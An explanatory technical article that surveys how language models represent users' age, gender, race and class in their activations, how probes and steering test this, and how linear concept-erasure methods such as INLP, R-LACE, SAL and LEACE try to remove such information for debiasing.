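# How language models encode age, gender, race and other social attributes, and what that means for removing bias

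## How a language model holds information about a person's age, gender or race

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The messages people give it often reveal social attributes, which are demographic properties, such as age, gender, race or class, that a text states or implies. Someone may write "I am 71", or mention a pension, a grandchild and a bad hip, and the model's answer can depend on that age. Models learn social attributes from human writing, where these attributes correlate with names, jobs, tastes and ways of speaking. Models also learn the stereotypes in that writing.

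To reduce bias related to an attribute such as gender, researchers can correct a model's outputs or change the numbers inside the model that carry the attribute. Changing those numbers requires some understanding of how they are organised. Many debiasing methods assume a simple organisation, in which each attribute lies along one or a few directions that researchers can find and remove.

### From text to activations

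A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector). In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each vector has 2,880 numbers and passes through 24 layers (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. For example, attention can add information from "nurse" to the vector for "she" a few words later.

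Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. If a and m stand for what the attention part and the MLP add at each layer, the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

leaving aside a rescaling step that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also omit from their notation. The vector at a given token and layer is an activation, or hidden state. Nothing in it is labelled "age". And because the parts only add, what an early layer writes can persist to the end, while several later parts may write the same information again.

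### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether an attribute can be read from them. For an attribute with two values, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, w·h + b, and picks a group based on whether the result is positive or negative. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, for example, wrote 2,500 artificial messages in which a user states a gender, a race and a class and mentions other people with different attributes. They recorded the activation at the last token of each message and trained one probe per attribute and layer. In the three larger models they studied, the best probes scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

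Such a score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can use. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have often taken it to show more than that. A flexible probe may learn the task on its own instead of reading something the model has already computed. One way to check for this is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

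A more awkward problem is that the text itself may reveal the attribute. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to read a user's age bracket, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, then trained an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, using only fragments of words and phrases and no language model. It reached 0.92 to 0.98, and for age it tied with the probe at 0.98. The conversations came from chatbots playing users with a given attribute, so the wording contained many cues. The probes' accuracy is therefore not enough to show that Llama has an internal representation of its user, though it may have one.

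Information that a classifier can decode from a model isn't necessarily prominent in it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a speech model tuned for transcription. A classifier can still identify speakers from the model's top layers with above-baseline accuracy, although speaker identity accounts for very little of what those layers contain.

### Linear, non-linear and entangled encoding

A language model encodes an attribute linearly when one can read the attribute, and change it, along one or a few fixed directions in the model's activations. If each message were a point in a room, with the writer's age rising steadily from the left wall to the right, the distance from the left wall would give the age, and moving a point to the right would make it resemble a message from an older writer. Reading the attribute means projecting the activation h onto the direction w, and changing it means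 replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength of the change. The conjecture that models hold most concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation and not a law.

Now suppose that the points for one group form a ball in the middle of the room and the points for another group form a shell around it. No flat partition separates them, and since both groups have the same average position, no single push turns one into the other. A classifier that measures distance from the centre tells them apart perfectly. This encoding is non-linear, meaning that only a non-linear classifier can recover some of the information about the attribute. Linear and non-linear encoding can coexist, with most of the information along a direction and the rest in a curved arrangement.

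In an entangled encoding, the direction for one attribute overlaps with the directions for other concepts. If the directions for age and retirement are 60 degrees apart, for example, moving a point two units along the age direction also moves it one unit along the retirement direction, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. An encoding can therefore be both linear and entangled. Even a clean direction for age may carry information about retirement or frailty, and a high probe score will not reveal this, because in most writing older people are also more often retired. Many researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. If so, some overlap is to be expected, because the directions cannot all be at right angles.

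Models' outputs contain hints of this mixing. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, asked 17 models that handle both images and text to rate how pleasant 900 pictures were from the standpoint of a young, middle-aged or older adult. In 16 of the 17, the older standpoint lowered the average rating. The models also used language about memory and vulnerability more often from the older standpoint in the short descriptions that accompanied the ratings, although the prompts differed only in the age they stated. Because these results come from outputs, they don't show where in the activations the models link age with vulnerability. For race and ethnicity, *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) examined models' internal features and found the information spread over many of them, with some models relying more on geography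 and others on language, culture or history.

### Four claims that run together

Papers on bias inside models tend to slide between four claims:

1. A classifier can decode the attribute from the activations.
2. The attribute lies along a direction.
3. The model uses the attribute when it computes its output.
4. That use produces bias.

Decoding, direction and use each need their own evidence. A successful linear probe is evidence that an attribute can be decoded from a model's activations, and some evidence that it is encoded as a direction, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed activations along the race direction, the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from shifted from Nigeria towards France. Pushing the opposite way shifted them back towards Nigeria.

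Removing an attribute doesn't settle whether the model used it. The output may stay the same because the model relied on another copy of the attribute, as Barez and colleagues point out, or it may change because the removal damaged something else.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows that how accurately a model represents a demographic group can differ from how much that representation affects its answers. The study compared 169 demographic groups inside the model Mistral-7B with the same groups' answers in American opinion surveys. At some places in the model, the distances between groups partly matched the distances between their real opinions (a rank correlation of up to 0.63). Yet swapping the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. The clearest causal effect appeared for combinations of race and political ideology,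 where the match between the model's distances and real opinions was among the poorest. These interventions covered one model and one layer at a time, so backup copies of the information in other layers could explain some of the missing effects.

It is also hard to show that using this information makes a model biased. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in models' activations that tracks how expert a user appears to be. Pushing activations along it raised the share of job applicants that Gemma-2-2B would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 24.8%, so the model can use this information. Stating a user's race or gender shifted the expertise score but hardly changed the reading level of the model's answers. Not all the shifts followed familiar stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B, for example, gave high scores to low-income,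 Black and Hispanic users. An internal difference between groups is a reason to look for harm, but showing harm requires finding it in the model's decisions.

### Knowing an age and treating someone worse for it

A model that advises on medicine doses should consider that a patient is 80, but using the same information to screen applicants for an accounting job would be discriminatory. Even within one task, it can be hard to decide which uses of age are legitimate. Fuentes and Mueller treat the difference between a child and an adult as relevant to expertise, which seems right, but they don't distinguish between adults of different ages, which is where most age discrimination in hiring occurs.

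A debiasing method can target the attribute itself or the link between the attribute and a decision. Erasing the attribute blocks uses of it that nobody thought to test, but also removes knowledge that may help the people concerned. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer give the example of dialect in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*. Dialect reveals something about a person's identity, but a model may also need it as context to understand them. Losing such knowledge is probably tolerable in a classifier that only sorts job applications, but may not be in a general assistant.

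Removing the link between a group and a stereotype preserves a model's knowledge of the group if the two can be separated. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this by having Gemma-2-9B match names to a gender or race, which has right answers, and match professions to a gender or race, which invites stereotypes. They then switched off selected features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features out of many. With the best-chosen features for gender, skew in the profession task fell by 6.1% and name recognition improved slightly. For race, skew fell by 34.2% and name recognition fell by 2.1%. Recognition and stereotyping were therefore at least partly separable for gender and race, but the experiment did not include age.

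### Yardsticks

Five measures recur in work on removing bias, and they answer different questions.

Researchers can measure how much of an attribute remains after an intervention by testing how accurately a probe predicts it. They should train a new probe on the altered activations, because the old one may miss information that has only moved. Any information about the attribute that the new probe recovers is called leakage. The goal is to reduce the new probe's accuracy to that of guessing, which is 25% for four equally common age brackets and 50% for two equally common genders.

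The true-positive-rate gap compares how often a classifier correctly identifies true cases in two groups. Suppose a classifier guesses professions from short biographies of 100 male and 100 female surgeons. If it labels 86 of the men and 72 of the women as surgeons, the true-positive rates are 0.86 and 0.72, and the gap is 0.14. Studies often combine the gaps for many professions by taking the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps extra weight. Gaps of 0.14 and 0.02, for example, combine to 0.10, while their plain average is 0.08. A method for removing bias can also close the gap by correctly identifying fewer of the male surgeons, so the gap means little without the classifier's overall accuracy.

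BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. A scene might mention a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old colleague and then ask which of them forgot the password. If the scene doesn't include enough information to answer, the correct choice is "cannot tell", and choosing the older colleague counts as relying on a stereotype. Other versions of the scene do include enough information. They are needed because a model that always answered "cannot tell" would score perfectly on the ambiguous versions.

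To measure the difference in interview rates, researchers give a model the same CV under names that suggest different groups, ask for a yes or no, and subtract one group's rate of "yes" from the other's. This is closer to a real decision than BBQ, but the measured difference depends on how selective the model is. In the hiring test of Fuentes and Mueller, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.3% of candidates before any intervention. At that rate, two equal-sized groups could differ by at most 9.4 percentage points, however biased the model might be when places are scarce.

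MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is a check on general ability. If the MMLU score falls along with bias, the intervention has probably damaged more than it was meant to. A steady score is weaker evidence that the intervention did no other damage, because a model's score would hardly change if it lost the ability to adapt medical advice to a patient's age.

### Four ways removal can fail

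Removing a linear direction fails most directly when the model also encodes the attribute non-linearly. Linear probes then do no better than guessing, but a more flexible classifier can still tell the groups apart, for example when one group's representations form a ball and the other's form a shell around it. How often this matters seems to depend on the data. Schröder and colleagues found that small neural networks rarely beat linear classifiers at detecting identity groups, but networks trained on Jigsaw, their largest dataset, did beat them, and the advantage carried over to other datasets.

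Removal can also fail when information about an attribute overlaps with other information. Deleting age then also deletes some of what the model holds about retirement or illness, perhaps without much benefit. One of the selection methods that Shan and Mueller tried for race lowered name-recognition accuracy by 14.5% and barely reduced the skew.

The direction for an attribute may differ between contexts, so a direction estimated from one kind of text may miss the attribute in another. In Robbani's study, the match between the survey data and the model's map of race and religion was 0.16 with one prompt wording and 0.45 with another, at the same place in the model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and found that outputs also vary with the cue. Because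 this finding is about outputs, it does not prove that the internal directions differ, but it gives little reason to trust a direction learned from explicit labels alone.

A model can also produce biased output without using a representation of the person's group. In Shan and Mueller's experiments, the features most responsible for profession stereotypes responded to formal and technical language, not to mentions of a group. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when the context mentioned a sport associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male occupation 82.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a sport associated with women. The sport may have changed the model's internal estimate of the user's gender, or it may have affected the recommendation directly. Removing gender from the activations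 would reduce this bias only to the extent that the sport affects the recommendation through that estimate.

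## Evidence that social attributes lie along directions

Methods that debias a model by deleting a direction rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three ideas that researchers have had in mind when they used the phrase:

- Changing a concept always moves a word's vector the same way, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
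- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Under some assumptions, they proved that these ideas coincide at the last step of a model's computation. There, the model compares its final activation λ with a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). For two candidate words, this means

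log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If all such word pairs differ along one shared direction g, the right-hand side is a positive number times λ·g. Projecting λ onto g, as a linear probe does, therefore gives the log-odds for every male–female pair, up to scale. To change only gender, one needs a vector v with v·g > 0 that is also at right angles to the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Adding v to λ then makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French words more likely relative to English ones.

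In Llama-2 7B, Park and colleagues found shared directions for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested, including male to female. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the male-to-female direction to the activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

That result concerns final activations and words that come in male and female forms. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn against using the theory to justify claims about middle layers, although experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure there. They also reject the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute. They therefore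 want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and how much error a linear readout may make.

Whether an attribute seems to lie along a direction can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of Othello games, in which linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white but 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. Similarly, the gender of a word, of a person in a story and of the user are three different features, and a direction that represents one may not represent the others.

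### Why the architecture makes directions plausible

The structure of the residual stream gives some reason to expect social attributes to lie along directions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which the parts of a model communicate. Each part begins by taking weighted sums of the stream's numbers, as a linear probe does. If an early part adds a vector u whenever a user says she is a woman, u stays in the stream until some part adds −u, and any part in between can detect it with one weighted sum. If the activations for one group formed a shell around those for another, detecting the group would take more computation.

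Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. We therefore have no reason to expect any single number in an activation to represent gender, so researchers look for directions instead.

The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* disputes how much follows from the residual stream's additivity. Adding a vector v at some layer changes the input to every later component, and these components process it non-linearly, so the final activation doesn't change by v or by any simple function of v. An MLP also starts with weighted sums but can then compute complicated functions of them, so a model could use a curved arrangement if training favoured one. The objection seems right, so although additivity makes directions convenient, only experiments can show that a model uses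 them.

### Reading a user's gender, race and class

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the most direct experiments on social attributes. They studied Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and two American models, GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B. The users in their 2,500 messages were male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. They added 500 ordinary questions that revealed none of these attributes, and translated a quarter of all the prompts into ten languages.

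At each model's best layer, the probes' average AUC, a ranking score, was 0.995 for Magistral, 0.999 for Qwen, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo. The best layer was halfway through Magistral but at layer 33 of 40 in Qwen. The probes still worked when users implied their gender with phrases such as "as a father", and when users had stated their attributes several turns earlier.

The same probes also worked on cues absent from their training, which is stronger evidence than their success on explicit statements, where the wording reveals the attribute. When users gave only a name, Magistral's probes separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984.

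For 50 occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes' gender scores with the share of women in each job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rank correlation was 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. Class scores tracked hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen.

In an earlier survey, 398 Americans placed sports, foods, clothes and other items on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS ordered 80.3% of item pairs as people did for gender and race, and 68.3% for class, where guessing would give 50%. For class, its agreement with people on music and clothes was barely better than guessing.

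A classifier that had only memorised phrases such as "I'm a woman" could not produce these rankings. But the rankings don't quite show that a model forms a belief about its user. The word "nurse" often occurs near words for women in ordinary text, so its vector may have a component along the gender direction whether the nurse is the user or someone else. Comparing "I am a nurse" with "my neighbour is a nurse" would help to separate the two explanations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked that their probes could distinguish users from third parties, but they used stated attributes, not occupations.

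The associations probably come from the training text. In OLMo's public training data, the share of women among people described as doing a job correlated at 0.80 with the job's gender score, computed from OLMo's activations. For sports, the correlation was 0.78.

### Testing whether the directions affect answers

To test whether the models use these directions, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added each probe's direction to the activations while the models generated text. Besides the effect of race on guesses about a user's parents, they found that the gender direction shifted guesses about the user's first name between Max and Luna, and the class direction shifted guesses about the user's home between Manhattan and the South Bronx. They asked each question 100 times at each strength of the added direction, and the answers changed progressively as the strength increased.

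A probe's accuracy does not guarantee that steering along its direction will change the model's answers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If we multiplied the first number in every activation by ten and adjusted the model to compensate, a steering vector's first number would have to grow tenfold to keep its effect, while a probe's first weight would have to shrink to a tenth. The steering results are therefore separate evidence that the directions matter. However, each steering question offered two answers chosen for their stereotypical associations, so the tests show that the directions can influence a guess but not how much they shape ordinary advice.

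Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's career experiment was closer to ordinary advice. They asked models which occupation would suit the user in each of 200 pairs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. GPT-5 refused explicit requests, but its advice varied with the user's sport, which the system prompt listed as a stored memory. GPT-OSS answered the explicit question, and its figures were 68.1% for men and 61.8% for women.

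The paper's text and one of its captions define the measure differently, so the size of GPT-5's bias is unclear. The text presents GPT-5's 82.7% and 62.5% as shares of stereotypically male jobs, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The caption describes the measure as the share of stereotypical recommendations, which would mean that GPT-5 recommended the male job only 37.5% of the time after a woman's sport, a gap of about 45 points.

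Under either interpretation, the experiment does not show that a gender direction caused the difference, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not probe or steer GPT-5's activations, which are not public.

### How explicit prompts flatter a probe

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how much probe scores depend on the test sentences. They tested linear probes on six models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), with markers such as "man" and "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. When every sentence contained a marker, the probes reached an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% did, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

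Most of that fall comes from the design of the test, since Hai and Li gave the unmarked sentences random labels. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of sentences, one from each group, in the right order. When 30% of sentences are marked, neither sentence has a marker in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), and a probe can rank these correctly only half the time, by chance. An ideal probe ranks the other 51% correctly. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.51 + 0.245, or about 0.755, for both linear and non-linear probes.

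Perfect or near-perfect AUC scores on explicit prompts can also hide large differences in how strongly a model represents an attribute. The AUC is above 0.997 once the groups are about four standard deviations apart, and further separation hardly changes it. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their templates into more natural sentences, the separation by gender in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8, but the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.984.

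Indirect cues may be much weaker than explicit ones. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Llama-3.1 identified Black users in 99.4% of cases when they stated their race, but in 14.5% when they wrote in dialect and in at most 11.2% when they gave a name. This is compatible with the high AUCs for names in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Names can shift activations slightly but consistently without moving them far enough for the model to identify the user as Black.

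Explicit and indirect cues to a social attribute may not share a direction. *Tracing the Latent Threads* describes separate probes for explicit mentions of race and for indirect cues, such as a patient's language or country. The neurons these probes identified only partly overlapped. The indirect probe for White patients pointed towards Russia and Eastern Europe because Russian was the most common language among White patients in the data, so the probe had learned a pattern specific to those patients as well as something about race.

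### Comparing linear and non-linear classifiers

If a non-linear classifier predicts an attribute better than a linear one, some of the information does not lie along a direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried a non-linear probe only on OLMo and found no significant improvement. Schröder and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on eight datasets and eleven families of models, including BERT, Llama, Pythia and OpenAI's embedding models.

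They averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens in a text. They then trained either a single linear layer or a network with one hidden layer to predict from these averages which identity groups applied to the text. Their score combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds). A perfect score is 1.

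Across all matched comparisons, the linear classifier did better. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.079, or about 8% of a standard deviation. The results varied considerably between datasets:

| Dataset | What the labels record | Linear score, by model family | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Gender, from pronouns in biographies | 0.97–1.00 | No clear difference |
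| WinoQueer | Groups in handwritten stereotypes | 0.99–1.00 | No clear difference |
| StereoSet | Groups in handwritten stereotypes | 0.54–0.99 | No clear difference |
| CrowS-Pairs | Groups in handwritten stereotypes | 0.24–0.80 | Linear (d = 0.35) |
| TwitterAAE | African American English dialect | 0.50–0.94 | Non-linear (d = 0.55) |
| Jigsaw | All identity groups mentioned | 0.16–0.60 | Non-linear (d = 0.47) |
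| SBIC | Groups targeted by hate speech | 0.08–0.31 | Linear (d = 0.10) |
| ImplicitHate | Groups targeted by hate speech | 0.11–0.23 | No clear difference |

A tie between the linear classifier and the network means little when both score very high or very low. On BIOS and WinoQueer, the linear classifier was already almost perfect, so the network had little room to improve on it. On ImplicitHate both did badly, which is better evidence about the difficulty of the task or the labels than about whether the encoding is linear. The datasets with intermediate scores are more informative, but their results are mixed. The TwitterAAE result is also incomplete, because training failed for many models.

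Which classifier did better also depended on the model. The non-linear classifier did better with all the DeBERTa models, Llama-3.2-1B, Pythia-410m and the large XLNet model, but not consistently with other members of the Llama, Pythia and XLNet families. The linear classifier did better with BERT, RoBERTa and OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models.

A more flexible classifier can score higher by learning the quirks of one dataset. Schröder and colleagues tested for this by training a linear classifier and a neural network on one dataset and testing them on others, using language models for which the network had looked promising. If the network had only learned quirks, its advantage should have disappeared. After training on Jigsaw, the network led by an average of 0.116 on unseen Jigsaw texts and by 0.039 to 0.070 on the other datasets. After training on SBIC, it usually did worse than the linear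 classifier, by as much as 0.144 on ImplicitHate. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, the network beat the linear classifier in most tests on a new dataset, including some after training on SBIC.

Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as SBIC or ImplicitHate. One plausible explanation is that non-linear information about identity groups is common, but small datasets contain too few examples for a network to learn it. The linear classifier's slight overall advantage would then partly reflect the size of bias datasets. Schröder and colleagues recommend trying linear methods first on small benchmarks. This is sensible advice for detecting a group, but it doesn't establish how models encode one.

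Random labels can expose a probe that learns the task on its own, and they also help to compare two probes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts each probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on real ones and compares the differences. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on real labels and 20% on random ones, while a network scores 93% and 35%. The network's three extra points probably come from memorisation, because its margin over random labels is 58 points, compared with 70 for the linear probe.

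### What the labels leave out

The labels in these datasets record different things. Jigsaw's annotators marked every group that a text mentions, while SBIC's marked only groups that a text attacks. A friendly sentence about Muslims would therefore get the Muslim label in Jigsaw's data but not in SBIC. Schröder and colleagues suspect that such differences, along with disagreement between annotators, explain some of the poor transfer from SBIC. Most of the labels describe people in the text, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's describe the user.

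Any two groups with different average activations define a direction, but three equally distant groups need two dimensions and four need three. A probe that separates Black from White users doesn't show where a model places Asian or Hispanic users. Robbani compared many groups at once and found that the distances between them also depend on which part of the model is measured. For groups defined by religion and party, distances in the output of the best single attention head had a correlation of 0.44 with real differences of opinion, compared with 0.17 for the best layer of the residual stream, after correcting for the choice of the best location.

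Two-way labels are especially limiting for attributes that vary by degree. A probe trained on "rich" and "poor" may not place middle incomes between them, and the weaker correlations with wages suggest that the class direction is a rough scale at best. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not test age, so we can't tell from their results whether a model places a 50-year-old between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

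### Why a tie does not guarantee removal

If a linear probe and a non-linear probe predict gender equally well from the same activations, then a direction is enough to predict gender. But deleting that direction may not remove the gender information, because the model may encode it twice.

Even if linear and non-linear probes are equally accurate before a direction is removed, a non-linear probe may still recover the attribute afterwards. Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the other two place women on a small circle around the origin and men on a larger one. A linear probe that uses the first number is always right, so a non-linear probe cannot beat it. If the first number is set to zero for everyone, the linear probe does no better than chance, but the non-linear probe can use the distance from the origin and is still always right.

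A second copy of the gender information can also be linear. If a fourth number matched the person's gender 90% of the time, a probe trained on the original activations could still not use it, because the first number is more reliable. After the first number is deleted, a new linear probe would use the fourth and be right 90% of the time.

A probe's direction can also include information about things other than the attribute. Park and colleagues give the example of training data in which French texts are disproportionately about men. A gender probe could then learn to rely partly on whether a text is in French, and deleting its direction would remove some information about language. Comparing probes before removal doesn't reveal either problem.

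## How linear erasure works and what it guarantees

Concept erasure transforms activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. Linear erasure does this only for linear classifiers. In 2016, researchers did it by deleting one hand-picked direction. By 2023, they had a formula called LEACE, which provably prevents linear classifiers from predicting the attribute on the data it is fitted to, while changing the activations as little as possible.

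### Projecting out a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Using vectors trained on Google News, they subtracted "he" from "she", "man" from "woman" and so on for ten pairs of words. They then computed the direction g, of length 1, that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they replaced the vector w with

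w − (w·g)g

and rescaled the result to length 1. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differed only along g, which leaves "babysit" equally close to both.

The method needs a list of words to leave unchanged, because words such as "mother" should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 such words with the help of dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million terms in the embedding. They then had the embedding complete analogies before and after the change, and asked crowdworkers to judge the results. The share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. For example, the embedding first completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and afterwards with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed.

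However, this procedure deletes only what lies along g. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) labelled the 7,500 GloVe word vectors furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she". They then removed the directions of ten word pairs, including he–she, but a linear classifier could still recover the labels with 80.7% accuracy. Many other directions correlate with gender, and people do not think of them when they list word pairs.

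### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed learning the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), takes a set of labeled activations and a number of rounds. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then removes the direction w that the classifier uses by replacing every activation x with x − (w·x)w/(w·w). That classifier can no longer predict the label, so the next round trains a new one on the modified activations. The process stops when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

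Ten rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the GloVe words to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on 393,423 short biographies, where a classifier had to guess each person's profession from 28 options. They ran 300 rounds on activations from BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once. The gap in true-positive rate between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

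INLP deletes more than necessary. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and two equally large groups have the mean activations (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Within each group, the two numbers are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Because the second number is less noisy, the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first, so INLP deletes the direction (1, 2). The group means become (0.6, −0.3) and (−0.6, 0.3). These still differ, so INLP runs again and deletes the only dimension left. Deleting the direction (1, 0.5), which joins the two original means, would have made them equal in one step.

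### A game between a classifier and a projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, reformulated the problem as a game. One player chooses a classifier's weights θ to predict the attribute y as well as possible. The other chooses a projection P, which deletes k directions, to make the prediction as bad as possible:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(y, θ·Px).

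INLP repeatedly finds the classifier that best predicts an attribute and deletes its direction, but deleting a different direction would generally make the attribute harder to predict. For linear regression, the 2022 paper proves that the right direction to delete is the covariance between the activations and the attribute, which is (1, 0.5) in the example above.

For classification, they found no such formula. Searching over projections directly is hard because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Their method, R-LACE, therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages. It alternates between small improvements to θ and small improvements to P.

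Using R-LACE to delete one direction from BERT's activations for the biographies reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% it would get by always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy barely changed. One round of INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0%, and 100 rounds reduced it to 53.2% but also lowered profession accuracy by seven points. However, R-LACE relies on gradual optimisation, which is slow, and there is no proof that it will reach the best solution.

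### Spectral removal

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents spectral attribute removal (SAL), a method that needs no classifier. SAL computes the covariance between every number in the activations and every label. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to rank directions by how strongly they vary with the labels, and deletes the top k directions from the activations.

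Deleting one direction from GloVe left a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender at 100%, and deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. With two groups and centred data, only one direction varies with the label, so the first deletion probably removed the average that all the words shared. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a related method that deletes only one direction, the difference between the two group means. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

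SAL is also much faster than INLP, computing the projection for the BERT biographies in 0.35 seconds rather than 35 minutes. It also works better when the attribute is closely tied to the task. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier to detect positive sentiment in tweets, with African American English making up 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. INLP reduced the true-positive-rate gap between dialects from 0.40 to 0.01, but it also reduced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.52, close to guessing. SAL reduced the gap to 0.18 and kept accuracy at 0.72.

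After either method, researchers usually have to retrain any classifier that uses the activations, because the old one relied on the erased information. SAL also ignores correlations among the numbers in an activation, so it changes the activations more than necessary. Later work extended SAL to several languages at once.

### LEACE: equal means

In *LEACE* (2023), researchers from EleutherAI, Bar-Ilan University, ETH Zürich and Booz Allen Hamilton proved that no linear classifier can predict a person's group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean activation. A linear eraser must therefore make these means equal. A constant guess ignores the activation and gives everyone the same prediction, such as "53% likely to be male". "Better" means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, as the usual training losses are.

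If all the groups have the same mean activation, no linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess under a convex loss. A classifier's average score over a group equals its score for the group's mean activation. Because the loss is convex, giving everyone in a group that average score never raises the average loss. When the means are equal, everyone then gets the same score, which is a constant guess. If the means differ, a classifier can start from the best constant guess and reduce its loss by shifting its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

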